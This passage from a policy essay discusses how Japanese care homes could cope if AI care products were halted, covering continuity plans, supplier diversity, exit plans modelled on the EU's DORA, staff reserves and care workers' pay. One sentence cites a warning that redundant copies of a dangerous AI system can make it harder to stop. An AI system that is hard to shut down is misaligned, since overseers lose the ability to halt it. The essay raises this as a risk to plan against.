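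Such a requirement could be added to continuity plans. Since 2024, Japanese care homes without a plan for infectious disease and natural disasters have lost 3 percent of their basic fee, and most other care services have lost 1 percent, according to a summary of the rules on the city of Moriyama's website. The rule does not cover technology failures. Adding them would take little work, since a home that has planned for half its staff catching influenza has already decided which tasks to drop first. But a plan only helps if the home has enough staff to carry it out, and a home can avoid the penalty without showing that it does.

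### Keeping faults small

If 1,000 care homes all use one supplier, a fault in its product affects every home, whereas if ten suppliers each serve 100 homes, a fault in one product affects only 100. Having ten suppliers makes each failure smaller, but it does not reduce the number of homes hit in an average year, because there are ten products that can fail instead of one. The 900 unaffected homes can lend staff, so f rises as w falls.

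In the 2040 calculation, a six-month halt to all care technology would leave 17 percent of care undone, the work of about 460,000 people. If no product did more than a third of the technology's work, and help from other homes raised f to 0.5, a fault in the largest product would leave about 3.5 percent undone, the work of about 95,000 people. Japan could spread the work across more products without making any home buy two systems. Its subsidies already use a catalogue of approved products, so prefectures could offer smaller subsidies for a product that most of their homes were using.

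This works only if the products are really different. Ten brands that use the same underlying model could all fail together, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that extra copies of a dangerous system can make it harder to stop. Older versions kept as backups have the same limit. A pressure mat that sounds a buzzer is a cruder substitute than last year's AI, but it is less likely to fail along with the current system.

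**Exit plans** make a customer find such links before anything goes wrong. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have one for any outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. The firm has to identify alternatives, work out how it would move its data and tasks to them, and test the plan. A single care home would struggle with the same paperwork, but a prefecture or a large care company could do it for many homes at once.

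A bank that leaves a supplier can usually switch to another or use its own IT department. A care home would have neither option if a government withdrew every product of one kind. Its exit plan would have to state who would do the work and how long they could keep doing it. The expected length of the halt would also affect hiring. Danish employers had to keep jobs open for nurses on leave, which may have led some to leave posts vacant rather than seek temporary replacements. A care home that expects its sensors back next month will similarly hesitate to hire, so regulators would help by announcing the shortest time a halt could last.

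### Do reserves need the very workers who are missing?

An obvious objection to most of these measures is that a country with too few care workers cannot keep some in reserve. This objection is decisive against an idle reserve. If a one-month halt happened once every ten years, a worker kept waiting for it would miss 119 months of ordinary care work to help for one month.

A useful reserve is staff whose current work can wait. Suppose AI saves a care home 20 percent of its working time, and the manager uses half of that to run the home with fewer staff and half to give residents more conversation and exercise. If the AI stops, staff can drop the extra activities and go back to the rounds. That gives an f of 0.5 without keeping anyone idle. However, the home saves less on wages, and residents lose activities they value for as long as the halt lasts.

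But that slack exists only if the home has more staff than it needs for essential care, and in the 2040 calculation it does not. With every device switched off, 2.15 million people working normal hours can do only 79 percent of the necessary care, however well they have practised. Adding automation would not help, because it would be switched off too. The objection is largely right about a complete halt that lasts for months.

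It is much weaker for smaller halts. Older versions, rival products, call bells and pressure mats all reduce the undone work without adding workers. Some workers also seem less scarce than others. Danish employers could not replace nurses even though the government expanded training and immigration, but they found enough assistants. A country preparing for a halt should therefore try hardest to keep its nurses and experienced night staff, whom it cannot replace quickly, and plan to recruit assistants when it needs them.

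Japan could also reduce the shortage of care workers by paying them more. ARC Watching puts their average pay 83,000 yen a month below the average for all industries. Closing that gap for 2.15 million people would cost about 2.1 trillion yen a year, nearly a hundred times the 22 billion yen set aside for care technology. This is by far the most expensive measure here, and nobody knows how many people it would attract. Unlike an idle reserve, the workers it attracted would look after residents every day, whether or not a halt came.
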